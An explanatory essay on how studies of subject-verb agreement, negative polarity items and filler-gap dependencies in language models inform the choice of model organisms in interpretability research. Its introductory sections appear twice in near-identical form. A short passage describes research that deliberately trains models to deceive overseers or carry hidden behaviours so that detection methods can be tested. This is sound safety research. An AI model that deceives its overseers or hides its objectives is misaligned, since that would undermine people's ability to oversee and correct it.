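# What research on grammar in language models teaches about choosing model organisms

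## What are these three grammatical phenomena, and what is a model organism?

A language model is a computer program that reads the beginning of a text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. Its developers train it on large amounts of text without teaching it any rules of grammar. From 2016 on, linguists and computer scientists tried to find out how much grammar such models learn anyway. Much of their work was on three phenomena: subject-verb agreement, negative polarity items (words such as "any" and "ever") and filler-gap dependencies (the link between a word such as "what" and an empty position later in the sentence). They used these phenomena roughly as geneticists use the fruit fly, which they study mostly to learn about other animals.

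Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside AI systems, now face a similar choice. They cannot study every behaviour, so they concentrate on a few, such as refusal (declining a request), sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and hidden objectives (aims a model pursues without disclosing them). The work on grammar began several years earlier, long enough ago for others to have checked many of its findings.

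### How a probability becomes a test of grammar

Researchers usually convert a word's probability into its surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability, which they measure in bits:

$$S(w \mid \text{context}) = -\log_2 p(w \mid \text{context})$$

A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and every further halving adds a bit. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 1/8 and "is" a probability of 1/32. Their surprisals are then 3 and 5 bits. The 2-bit gap means that the model gives the correct verb four times the probability of the wrong one, so it passes this item. The surprisal of a whole sentence is the sum of its words' surprisals, because the words' probabilities multiply. Some tests compare full sentences, while others, such as those in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier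 and colleagues, 2020), compare only the critical word or region.

"The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are" form a minimal pair because they differ in one respect and only the first is acceptable. The pairing matters because a sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to grammar. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was a very unlikely string of words when he published it in 1957, but English speakers recognise it as grammatical.

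Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, turned this informal reasoning into a small theory. A writer has a message *m* in mind and either puts it into words correctly (*g* = 1) or makes an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string *s* is the sum over all the ways in which it could have come about:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

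Suppose writers make errors at a small rate ε, and *K* different errors are possible at any one step. If we ignore slips that started from other messages, the correct sentence for a message *m* has a probability of about (1 − ε)·P(*m*), and a version with one particular error has a probability of about ε(1 − ε)·P(*m*)/*K*. The ratio of the first to the second is *K*/ε, which doesn't depend on the probability of the message.

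By the same algebra, P(*m*) no longer cancels if the two sentences in a pair express different messages. A well-calibrated model may then assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself", because people write about some "he" far more often than about anyone named Cordelia. Even a one-letter difference can change the message enough to cause this problem. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues found that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people usually write about only one moon.

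Critics of the method object that people can reject a single sentence without comparing it to another, so if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones. The theory above predicts no such threshold, because a grammatical sentence with an odd message can easily be less probable than an ungrammatical one with an ordinary message. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested this on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Probability separated unpaired sentences poorly, but differences in probability within pairs tracked differences in human judgements. I think this answers the threshold argument but not the whole objection, because people can also judge one sentence alone, while a minimal pair measures a preference between two.

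## What are these three grammatical phenomena, and what is a model organism?

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and computes the probability of each possible next word. Its developers train it on large amounts of text without teaching it any rules of grammar. From 2016 on, linguists and computer scientists studied how much grammar these models learn anyway. Much of their work examined three phenomena: subject-verb agreement, negative polarity items (words such as "any" and "ever") and filler-gap dependencies (the link between a word such as "what" and an empty position later in the sentence). These phenomena served as model organisms, roughly as the fruit fly does for geneticists, who study it mostly to learn about other animals.

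Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside AI systems, now face a similar choice. They cannot study every behaviour, so they concentrate on a few, such as refusal (declining a request), sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and hidden objectives (aims that a model pursues without disclosing them). The work on grammar began several years earlier, and other people have since checked many of its findings.

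### How a probability becomes a test of grammar

Researchers usually convert a word's probability into its surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability, which they measure in bits:

$$S(w \mid \text{context}) = -\log_2 p(w \mid \text{context})$$

A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit. Suppose a model has read "The keys to the cabinet" and gives "are" a probability of 1/8 and "is" a probability of 1/32. The surprisal of "are" is then 3 bits and that of "is" 5 bits. The 2-bit difference means that the model gives "are" four times the probability of "is", so it passes this item. Whole sentences can be compared the same way, because word probabilities multiply and surprisals therefore add. Some tests compare only the critical word or region, as Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) did in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic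 Generalization in Neural Language Models*, while others compare full sentences.

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, where only one is acceptable. For example, "The keys to the cabinet are lost" is acceptable, but changing "are" to "is" makes it unacceptable. The pairing matters because a sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to grammar. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was a very unlikely string of words when the linguist Noam Chomsky published it in 1957, but English speakers recognise it as grammatical.

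Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, turned this informal reasoning into a small theory. A writer has a message *m* in mind and either puts it into words correctly (*g* = 1) or makes an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string *s* is the sum over all the ways in which it could have come about:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

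Suppose writers make errors at a small rate ε, and there are *K* different errors they could make at any one step. If we ignore errors made while expressing other messages, the correct sentence has a probability of about (1 − ε)·P(*m*), where P(*m*) is the probability of the message, and a version with one particular error has a probability of about ε(1 − ε)·P(*m*)/*K*. Dividing the first by the second gives *K*/ε, which depends on the error rate and the number of possible errors but not on the probability of the message.

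The same algebra explains how a pair can mislead. If the two sentences express different messages, P(*m*) no longer cancels. A well-calibrated model may give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because people write about a "he" far more often than about anyone named Cordelia. Even a one-letter difference can change the message. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people usually write about only one moon.

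Critics of the method object that people can reject a sentence without comparing it to another, so if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones. The theory above gives no reason to expect a threshold, since a correct sentence with an odd message can easily be less probable than a faulty sentence with an ordinary one. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested this on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Probability separated unpaired sentences poorly, but differences within pairs tracked the differences in human judgements. This answers the objection about a threshold, but a minimal pair still measures a preference between two strings, while people can also judge one string alone.

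Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical has a different drawback, which is that the model must also know what "grammatical" means. A model that had never learned the word could fail even if it understood sentence structure as well as one that had.

### Agreement, and two kinds of rule

An English verb in the present tense agrees with its subject, as in "the key is on the table" and "the keys are on the table". Other words can come between the subject and the verb. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the noun nearest the verb is "cabinet", which is singular, while the subject, "keys", is plural. Linguists call such a noun an attractor because it can lead speakers to use the wrong verb form.

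A linear rule for choosing the verb uses only the order of the words. One such rule is "agree with the most recent noun", which gives "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". A hierarchical rule uses the way phrases nest inside one another. Here the subject is the whole phrase "the keys to the cabinet", which contains the smaller phrase "to the cabinet" and has "keys" as its main noun, or head. A rule that makes the verb agree with the head of the subject gives "are".

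Replacing "most recent" with "first" gives the right verb in this sentence but the wrong one in others. Consider two phrases adapted from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), "the toys of the boy" and "the toys that the boy". They have the same nouns in the same order, but the next verb should be plural after the first and singular after the second ("the toys that the boy likes"), because "that" opens a new clause with its own subject.

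| Words so far | Most recent noun | First noun | Head of the verb's subject (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key | singular | singular | singular |
| The keys to the cabinet | singular | plural | plural |
| The toys that the boy | singular | plural | singular |

The top row shows the typical case in running text, where all three rules agree. A model could therefore score very well on ordinary sentences with a shortcut, a simple rule that gives the right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure. A test can distinguish the rules only with sentences on which they disagree. Linzen and colleagues, whose experiments started this line of research, note that the most-recent-noun rule fails whenever the last noun before the verb is an attractor.

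### Negative polarity items

English speakers accept "She does not drink milk anymore" and reject "She drinks milk anymore". *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to introduce negative polarity items (NPIs), which are words and phrases that are acceptable only in certain contexts, typically under negation. Here the NPI is "anymore", and "not" is its licensor, the expression that makes it acceptable. Questions ("Does she ever drink milk?"), conditionals and comparisons can also license some NPIs. "Either" is acceptable in fewer contexts than "ever", so "Does she drink milk either?" is unacceptable.

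A licensor must also stand in the right place. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues include this pair in their tests:

- Acceptable: "No managers that respected the guard have had any luck."
- Unacceptable: "The managers that respected no guard have had any luck."

Both sentences have "no" before "any", so a linear rule that requires only an earlier negative word would accept both. In the first, "no" belongs to the subject of the main clause and applies to the whole clause. In the second, "no" is inside a relative clause and negates only what the managers respected. *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* (2018) describes an experiment with four versions of each sentence, in which "no" appears in the position that licenses "any", in the relative clause, in both or in neither. This design measures the effect of each position separately.

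NPIs mix structure with meaning more than agreement does. Whether a context licenses "ever" depends largely on what the context means, but Güven and colleagues point out that people react to an unlicensed NPI much as they react to a structural error. This mix makes a model's failure on an NPI harder to interpret, because the model may have missed the nesting of the clauses, the meaning of the licensor or the way that particular word is used.

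### Filler-gap dependencies and islands

The word "what" in "I know what the lion devoured \_\_ at sunrise" names the thing eaten, but it stands at the front of its clause instead of after the verb. "What" is the filler, and the empty position after "devoured" is the gap. A sentence that has only one of them is ungrammatical. "I know that the lion devoured at sunrise" has a gap but no filler, and "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise" has a filler but no gap, because "a gazelle" takes the position after the verb.

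A gap contains no word, so it has no surprisal of its own. Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, measured surprisal on the words just after it and over the rest of the clause, in all four combinations of "what" or "that" with a gap or a filled position. They then calculated

$$[S(\text{what, no gap}) - S(\text{that, no gap})] - [S(\text{what, gap}) - S(\text{that, gap})]$$

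If a model links fillers to gaps, "what" should make a filled position more surprising and a gap less surprising. The first bracket is then positive and the second negative, so subtracting the second from the first gives a large positive total. A total of zero means the model does not link fillers to gaps.

The filler can be many words and several clauses away from its gap, but the gap can't be inside certain parts of a sentence, which linguists call islands. "I know what Alex said that your friend devoured \_\_ at the party" is acceptable, but replacing "that" with "whether" makes it unacceptable, because a clause that begins with "whether" is an island. A relative clause attached to a noun is also an island, which is why English speakers reject "I know who the family bought the painting that depicted \_\_ last year". A linear rule that only required the filler to come before the gap would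 accept all of these sentences. They differ in acceptability because of which phrases enclose the gap. If a model has learned that a type of clause is an island, the total in the formula should shrink or fall to zero when the gap moves inside such a clause.

The right answer is less settled for islands than for agreement. Linguists still dispute whether islands are rules of grammar or by-products of limited memory and of how people organise information, and speakers do not reject every island sentence outright. Wilcox and colleagues therefore tested only whether the models capture the statistical link between filler and gap, and did not use the models to sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical.

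### Model organisms in biology

A model organism is a species that biologists study closely to learn about others. Examples in Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda's *Modeling versatility as the hallmark of model organisms* (2026) are the fruit fly, the African clawed frog and a small weed, thale cress. The paper uses the philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli's distinction between representational target and representational scope. The target is the phenomena that scientists use a species to study, and the scope is how far the results extend to other species. For the axolotl, a salamander that regrows lost limbs, regeneration is a target. The scope of the findings includes other salamanders and perhaps more distant four-limbed animals, such as humans.

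Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda argue that scope belongs to each model that scientists build from an animal, not to the animal itself. One result from a mouse may hold only for its close relatives and another for nearly all animals. Similarly, one finding about agreement may extend to other constructions while the next does not, so the question "is agreement a good model organism?" has no single answer.

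Common descent gives biologists reason to expect that some findings in one species will hold in another, but doesn't guarantee it. Rats and mice process aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould, in broadly similar ways, but mice have an extra means of detoxifying it that humans lack. Toxicologists could therefore extrapolate its cancer risk to humans from rats but not from mice. *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* (Athéa and Heck, 2026) recounts this case and concludes that a species is valid as a model only for a given research question. It also argues that biologists should state how far cost, breeding speed and the availability of tools influenced their choice.

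Their review distinguishes exemplars from surrogates. An exemplar shows the phenomenon naturally, as a zebrafish embryo shows cell migration. In a surrogate, researchers have to induce it. Mice, for example, do not spontaneously develop Huntington's disease, so scientists insert the mutation that causes it in humans.

### Two uses of the term in AI

AI researchers use "model organism" in two senses that correspond closely to this division. The first is a network or behaviour chosen for close study in the hope that the findings hold more widely. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) ask which network should be the fruit fly of their field. Their ideal network is open, needs little computing power to run and is representative of many systems. Other laboratories should be able to repeat its training, and there should be several copies trained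 from different random starting values. Researchers had mostly worked with networks that met only some of these conditions, such as GPT-2. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues also warn of "streetlight interpretability", in which people pick tasks because they are simple to define and study, and so get a misleading impression of how hard the rest will be.

Some linguists and cognitive scientists adapt this first use by treating the language model as a stand-in for the human speaker. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) do this in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) likewise presents language models as a candidate model organism for human language, which no other animal has. Findings must then generalize from networks to people, a bigger step than generalizing from one network to another.

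The second use dates from a proposal by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023) calls for "in vitro demonstrations" of dangerous failures, in which researchers deliberately produce a model that, for example, deceives its overseers, and then study it. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a later talk, compares this to creating a disease in laboratory mice. A trained model organism is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned (trained further) to show a known behaviour, so that they can test methods for finding it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), for instance, includes five such models, each with a well-behaved control.

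Agreement is an exemplar in this scheme, because language models learn it, to whatever degree they do, from ordinary training on text. A trained model organism is a surrogate. It is very convenient because the experimenters know what they put in, but a behaviour installed on purpose may not resemble the same behaviour when it develops unprompted, a doubt that does not arise for agreement. The 2023 proposal acknowledges a trade-off in how much researchers steer the model, since heavy steering shows only that a behaviour is possible, while light steering gives evidence about how likely it is to arise by itself.

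Whichever kind they use, researchers commit to a testbed: a phenomenon or behaviour, with its test materials, that they and others will use in many studies. Agreement, NPIs and filler-gap dependencies can help us judge what makes a testbed good or bad, because researchers have since tested the early findings on other constructions, other languages and newer models.

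## Why was subject-verb agreement chosen first, and what did the early experiments show?

Linzen and colleagues chose subject-verb agreement partly for its standing in linguistics and psychology and partly because it was easy to test. They could have started with negative polarity items or reflexive pronouns such as "herself", which also depend on sentence structure and which they mention in their 2016 paper.

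### The case for agreement

Linguists had long treated agreement as evidence that people represent sentences as nested phrases. Any number of words can come between a subject and its verb. In one of Linzen and colleagues' examples, which begins "The building on the far right that's quite old and run down is", ten words separate "building" from "is". A model that looks back over a fixed number of words will fail when the gap is longer. Even a model with a longer memory can be misled by attractors, which are nouns between the subject and verb that differ from the subject in number.

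The rule also has few exceptions. In *Broken Agreement*, the psychologists Bock and Miller (1991) called it "perhaps the most straightforward and clearly syntactic of all syntactic operations". They also measured how often people get it wrong. Forty students heard the beginnings of sentences, such as "The key to the cabinets", and had to quickly repeat and complete each one. Of 1,280 responses, 63 (4.9%) contained an agreement error, and 57 of those errors came after beginnings in which the two nouns differed in number. Nearly all of the 57 followed a singular subject and a plural attractor. People seldom made errors with the opposite type, such as "The keys to the cabinet", which became the standard example in work on language models.

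Bock and Miller also lengthened some of the beginnings, for example to "The key to the ornate Victorian cabinets". This did not reliably change the number of errors, so people did not seem to be simply forgetting a distant subject. Results like these gave researchers a human pattern to compare with the models' mistakes, and Arehalli and Linzen (2024) were still making such comparisons decades later.

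In the early 1990s, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman had already tried neural networks on this kind of problem. He trained small recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, on a miniature artificial language that imitated English relative clauses. According to Linzen and colleagues, he found that a network learned the language only under very specific conditions, and later researchers disputed some of his conclusions. Such artificial languages often contained far more complicated sentences than real text does. Elman's work therefore left open whether a network could learn the structure of a real language from ordinary writing, where hard cases are rare.

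Subject-verb agreement was easy to test. The answer is either singular or plural, so scoring is simple. Published text nearly always has the right verb form, so a program can take any sentence with a present-tense verb, cut it off just before the verb and use the verb's number as the answer, without identifying the subject. Linzen and colleagues needed a parser, a program that works out sentence structure, only to sort the test sentences by difficulty afterwards.

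### The 2016 experiments

Linzen and colleagues extracted about 1.35 million such problems from Wikipedia. They used 9% for training and 1% for validation (deciding when to stop training), and kept the other 90% for testing. Researchers usually use most of their data for training, but Linzen and colleagues needed a very large test set to have enough examples of rare constructions.

They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the most successful type of recurrent network at the time. After each word, an LSTM updates its hidden units, a fixed-size set of numbers that serves as its memory of the sentence so far. Theirs had only 50 hidden units. It received each word as an arbitrary symbol rather than a string of letters, so it could not use the final "s" of "keys" to recognise a plural.

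They trained versions of this network on four tasks. Three were supervised, meaning that the training examples came with the correct grammatical answer. The fourth was ordinary language modelling.

| Training task | What the network received | What it had to produce | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | The words before the verb | Singular or plural | 0.83% |
| Verb inflection | The same words and the verb's singular form | Singular or plural | 0.80% |
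| Grammaticality judgement | A whole sentence, with the wrong verb form in half of the cases | Grammatical or ungrammatical | 2.5% |
| Language modelling | The words so far | The next word | 6.78% |

The language model made an error when it gave the wrong form of the verb a higher probability than the right one. Its error rate was 6.78%, higher than that of networks that saw only nouns. Linzen and colleagues trained these networks to predict the verb's number from the nouns of each sentence in their original order, without anything that showed how the nouns were related. These networks made errors on 4.2% of the problems when they received only common nouns and 4.5% when they also received names and pronouns. About 95% of agreement in Wikipedia is therefore predictable from a list of nouns, so the overall error rate is very weak evidence of whether a model has learned grammar.

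The informative cases are those with attractors. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the number-prediction network made errors on 6.5% of sentences with singular subjects and 5.4% of those with plural subjects. The noun-only networks failed on 40% to 46% of these. With four attractors, the number-prediction network's error rate rose to 17.6%, while that of the noun-only networks reached 84%. Always answering "singular" would have given an error rate of 32%. The number-prediction network must have been using some words other than nouns, probably ones such as "of" and "that", which mark how phrases fit together.

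Its errors on relative clauses support this reading. Among sentences with exactly one attractor, the error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause, 9.9% with a relative clause that began with a word such as "that", and 25% when the writer had left that word out, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill". When no nouns came between the subject and the verb, the network did about as well at 15 words as at shorter distances, which resembles what Bock and Miller found in people.

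Some mistakes had little to do with sentence structure. The network wrongly chose a plural verb after "The ship that the player drives", possibly because "drives" can also be a plural noun. English has many such words, and they caused problems again in later tests.

The language model did much worse on the hard cases. It made errors on about a third of the sentences with one attractor and roughly 70% of those with four. A model that merely failed to track the subject would be wrong about half the time, so the attractors were biasing its predictions towards the wrong form.

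Linzen and colleagues recognized that their language model might simply have been too small. It had 50 units for choosing among 10,000 words, while the number-prediction network had the same number for answering a single yes-or-no question. They therefore tested a much larger language model from Google, which had two layers of 8,192 units and about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and was trained on a billion words. On samples of 500 sentences for each number of attractors, the Google model failed on 28.5% of the sentences with one attractor, compared with 32.6% for their own small model on the same sentences. With four attractors, the Google model did worse than always guessing "singular".

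They concluded that an LSTM can learn agreement with explicit supervision, but that language modelling alone is not enough. They recommended adding training on grammatical tasks for any system that needed to handle such dependencies. This was a reasonable inference given the Google result, but it held for less than two years.

### How the negative result fell

Bernardy and Lappin's *Using Deep Neural Networks to Learn Syntactic Agreement* (2017) provided the first contrary evidence. They used about 24 million examples and a language model with two layers of roughly a thousand units each. This model was still far smaller than Google's, but it clearly outperformed both language models from 2016.

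This comparison has a weakness, because Bernardy and Lappin kept only the 100 most common words and replaced the rest with part-of-speech labels that also marked nouns and verbs as singular or plural. They admit that this added an element of supervision. The result also depended on the scoring. Their model did well when they compared the singular and plural forms of the verb in the sentence, as Linzen and colleagues had done. When they instead compared the total probability of all singular verbs with that of all plural verbs, the same model did no better than the small one from 2016.

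Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, including Linzen, made a stronger case in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). They trained LSTMs purely as language models on Wikipedia text in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, with about 90 million words per language and up to 650 units per layer. For each language, they tried 68 combinations of settings and reported the average result of the five models that predicted ordinary text best.

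Gulordava and colleagues also addressed the doubt that models in earlier tests could have relied on meaning instead of grammar. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could choose "bark" over "barks" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, without identifying which noun is the subject. To remove this clue, they made nonce sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless. They replaced each content word, such as a noun, verb or adjective, with a random one of the same grammatical type, and kept words such as "the" and "for". "It presents the case for marriage equality and states", for instance, became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". They made nine nonce versions of each original sentence. In all of them, at least three words came between the two words that had to agree.

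| Language | Original sentences | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on nonce versions | Always choosing the commoner form, nonce versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1% | 85.5% | 54.1% |
| English | 41 | 81.0% | 74.1% | 42.5% |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7% | 80.8% | 63.1% |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1% | 88.8% | 54.0% |

In every language, the networks were less accurate on the nonce sentences, which had no meaning, than on the originals, but they stayed well above the baseline. Italian speakers who chose between the two forms online also did worse on the nonce sentences, getting 88.4% right compared with 94.5% of the originals. They were only two or three percentage points more accurate than the networks. A drop on nonce sentences therefore doesn't by itself show that a model lacks grammar.

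The English figures are less certain because they come from only 41 original sentences. Each sentence counts for 2.4 percentage points, and the 81.0% has a sampling margin of error of about 12 points either way. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, ran the published English model on the same sentences and got 78.1% on the originals and 70.7% on the nonce versions. They could not explain why their results differed from the published ones, but the difference on the originals is about one sentence.

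The English average also combines two constructions that moved in opposite directions. When a clause separated the subject from its verb, accuracy fell from 89.6% on the original sentences to 68.7% on the nonce versions. When two verbs joined by a word such as "and" had to match, it rose from 67.5% to 82.5%. Gulordava and colleagues attribute the low score on the originals to ambiguous sentences such as "if you have any questions or need", where the noun "needs" would also be acceptable. Their method of making nonce sentences avoided most such words, so the rise probably reflects clearer test items rather than better grammar. Because of this rise, the average fell by only 7 points, while accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell by 21, so the meaning of the words was probably helping the model a good deal in English. The corresponding drop was also 21 points in Hebrew but less than one point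 in Italian.

Finally, Gulordava and colleagues tested their English model on the 2016 sentences, leaving out any that had appeared in its training text. It made far fewer errors than Google's model had in 2016 and came close to the network that Linzen and colleagues had trained with supervision. They attributed this to careful tuning of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each training step, but left open which differences mattered most.

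### Size, tuning and an unexplained gap

Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, came closer to an answer because they changed less of Linzen and colleagues' setup. They kept the same Wikipedia data, training and test split, and vocabulary, and trained language models of four sizes. The table gives the percentage of errors by number of attractors. The top-row figures for two or more attractors are approximate because Kuncoro and colleagues read them from a chart.

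| Language model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units, 2016 | 6.8 | 32.6 | ≈50 | ≈65 | ≈70 |
| 50 units, retuned | 2.4 | 8.0 | 15.7 | 26.1 | 34.7 |
| 150 units | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 14.3 | 17.6 |
| 250 units | 1.4 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 9.7 | 13.9 |
| 350 units | 1.3 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 13.8 |
| Google's model, tested again | 2.8 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 21.8 | 20.0 |

A network with 350 units made errors on 13.8% of sentences with four attractors, compared with 17.6% for the supervised network from 2016. Its training text contained only about 3 million words, so lack of data had not been the obstacle.

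Kuncoro and colleagues conclude that the networks succeed "provided they have enough capacity", but in their own results tuning mattered at least as much. With four attractors, tuning the settings alone cut the error rate of a 50-unit network from about 70% to 35%. Increasing the network from 50 to 350 units cut it by another 21 points, with nearly all of that improvement reached by 250 units. In their talk on the paper, they noted that capacity and the amount of training text did not fully explain the results.

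The bottom row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the 2016 conclusion. Kuncoro and colleagues downloaded the Google model and tested it again, also on samples of 500 sentences. With one attractor it made 8.0% errors, where Linzen and colleagues had reported 28.5%, so the result that had seemed to rule out size as an explanation did not replicate. Sampling error on 500 sentences is about four points, too small to account for the gap, and size and training can't account for it either, because the model was the same. Kuncoro and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the most likely cause seems to be some detail in how one of the two teams fed the sentences to the model or read off its probabilities.

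Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, would not have revealed most of this. It is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per word in bits, so lower is better. Increasing the model from 50 to 150 units changed perplexity by only about 10% but halved errors on sentences with four attractors. Those sentences make up 0.05% of the test set, so a model can fail on nearly all of them without any visible effect on its perplexity. Gulordava and colleagues did find that models with lower perplexity tended to be better at agreement, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.78 depending on the language, but they compared only LSTMs.

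When models differ in design, the one with higher perplexity can still make fewer agreement errors. Kuncoro and colleagues also tested recurrent neural network grammars, which build a tree of phrases as they go and combine each finished phrase into a single unit. These had higher perplexity than the best LSTM, but over ten training runs they averaged 8.9% errors on sentences with four attractors, compared with 14.1% for the LSTM. The benefit came from the way the network combined phrases, not from the extra information about structure. An ordinary LSTM given the same trees, written as brackets among the words, did no better than one that saw only words. A built-in bias towards structure thus helped with the hardest sentences, although LSTMs without one had already done far better than the 2016 results suggested.

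### What one failed network could show

The 2016 conclusion was about a whole class: LSTMs that learn only by predicting the next word. The evidence came from two members of that class. Call the general claim *H*, and let *q* be the probability that the particular network under test would fail even if *H* were false, for instance because it was too small or badly tuned. If *H* is true, the network is certain to fail. By Bayes' rule, the probability of *H* after seeing a failure is

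$$P(H \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{P(H)}{P(H) + q\,(1 - P(H))}$$

Suppose someone starts with *P*(*H*) at 50%. If *q* is 0.1, because the network is large and well trained, a failure raises the probability of *H* to 91%. If *q* is 0.8, it rises only to 56%. These values are illustrative, but they show why the Google model mattered so much. *q* was high for the 50-unit network, which Linzen and colleagues had trained only once because language models were slow to train, but it seemed low for Google's model. Without the Google result, the evidence for *H* was close to that in the second example. Bernardy and Lappin had warned in 2017 against drawing strong conclusions about a whole class of networks before trying more designs.

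The finding still holds for small networks, which learn the task more efficiently when trained on it directly. At 50 units, supervised training produced about half as many errors as even the retuned language model on sentences with four attractors (17.6% against 34.7%). The mistake was to treat this difference between small networks as a limit on what language modeling could ever achieve.

*On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) reports that other kinds of network also largely succeed at long-distance agreement, including convolutional networks and Transformers, the design behind today's large language models. Jia (2019), in a blog post that shares its title with Kuncoro and colleagues' paper, cites error rates of 3% to 4% for BERT, an early Transformer, on sentences with one to four attractors. BERT's input included the words after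 the verb as well as those before it, so its scores are not directly comparable with the LSTMs'.

These successes show that such networks can learn agreement from text, but they don't show what the networks learned. For example, in about 80% of the sentences with several attractors, the subject was also the first noun, so a model could have scored well by remembering that noun.

Success on agreement did not guarantee success on other constructions either. Jia points out that the agreement test works only because English marks the link between subject and verb on a word. English has no comparable marking to show which word a prepositional phrase belongs to, so the same method cannot test that. In 2016, Linzen and colleagues had predicted that a network sophisticated enough to handle agreement would probably also improve on other structure-dependent phenomena, including pronouns and negative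 polarity items. They added that negative polarity items depend heavily on meaning, that filler-gap dependencies might require richer representations, and that only experiments could settle how far the results would extend. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) then reported that an LSTM language model did poorly on many constructions in a set of artificial sentence pairs covering agreement, reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items.

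## What did negative polarity items add?

Negative polarity items (NPIs) are a harder test than agreement because the rule for "any" or "ever" involves the meaning of a sentence as well as its structure. In *NPIs Aren't Exactly Easy*, DeCarlo, Palmer and colleagues (2023) suggest three reasons why language models had more trouble with NPIs. First, many kinds of context license NPIs, and different NPIs accept different contexts. Second, every clause with a tensed verb gives a model an example of agreement, while many contexts that could license an NPI don't contain one. Third, any number of clauses can separate an NPI from its licensor, as in "I don't want to try to see anyone". Children find NPIs hard too, and Güven and colleagues cite evidence that 11- and 12-year-olds do not yet understand them as adults do.

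### A rule that linguists still dispute

According to the best-known account, NPIs are acceptable in downward-entailing contexts, which are those that allow inferences from a general term to a more specific one. Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, give an example. Everyone who has been to Paris has been to France, so "been to Paris" is the more specific description. "I haven't been to France" entails "I haven't been to Paris", but "I have been to France" doesn't entail "I have been to Paris". In symbols, a context *C* is downward entailing if

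$$C(B) \Rightarrow C(A) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B$$

Here *A* is the set of people who have been to Paris, *B* is the set of people who have been to France, and *C* is the negation. An upward-entailing context allows the opposite inference, from *A* to *B*.

The account also works for some sentences without a negative word. *Do Language Models Understand Anything?* (Jumelet and Hupkes, 2018) gives the example "Every student left", which entails "Every tall student left". As the account predicts, "Every student with any sense left" is acceptable. "Some student left" does not entail "Some tall student left", and "Some student with any sense left" is unacceptable.

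Other sentences don't fit. Esipova, Theiler and Champollion (2020), in *Introduction to Semantics*, point out that questions license NPIs, although a question is neither true nor false and so has no entailments in the ordinary sense. "Exactly two people have ever seen the Loch Ness monster" is also acceptable. But "Exactly two people ate cookies" doesn't entail "Exactly two people ate chocolate cookies", because one of them may have eaten another kind. Alexandropoulou, Bylinina and Nouwen tested "any" in contexts like this, which are neither upward nor downward entailing, and found that the surrounding context affected whether people accepted the word and that results differed between quantifiers.

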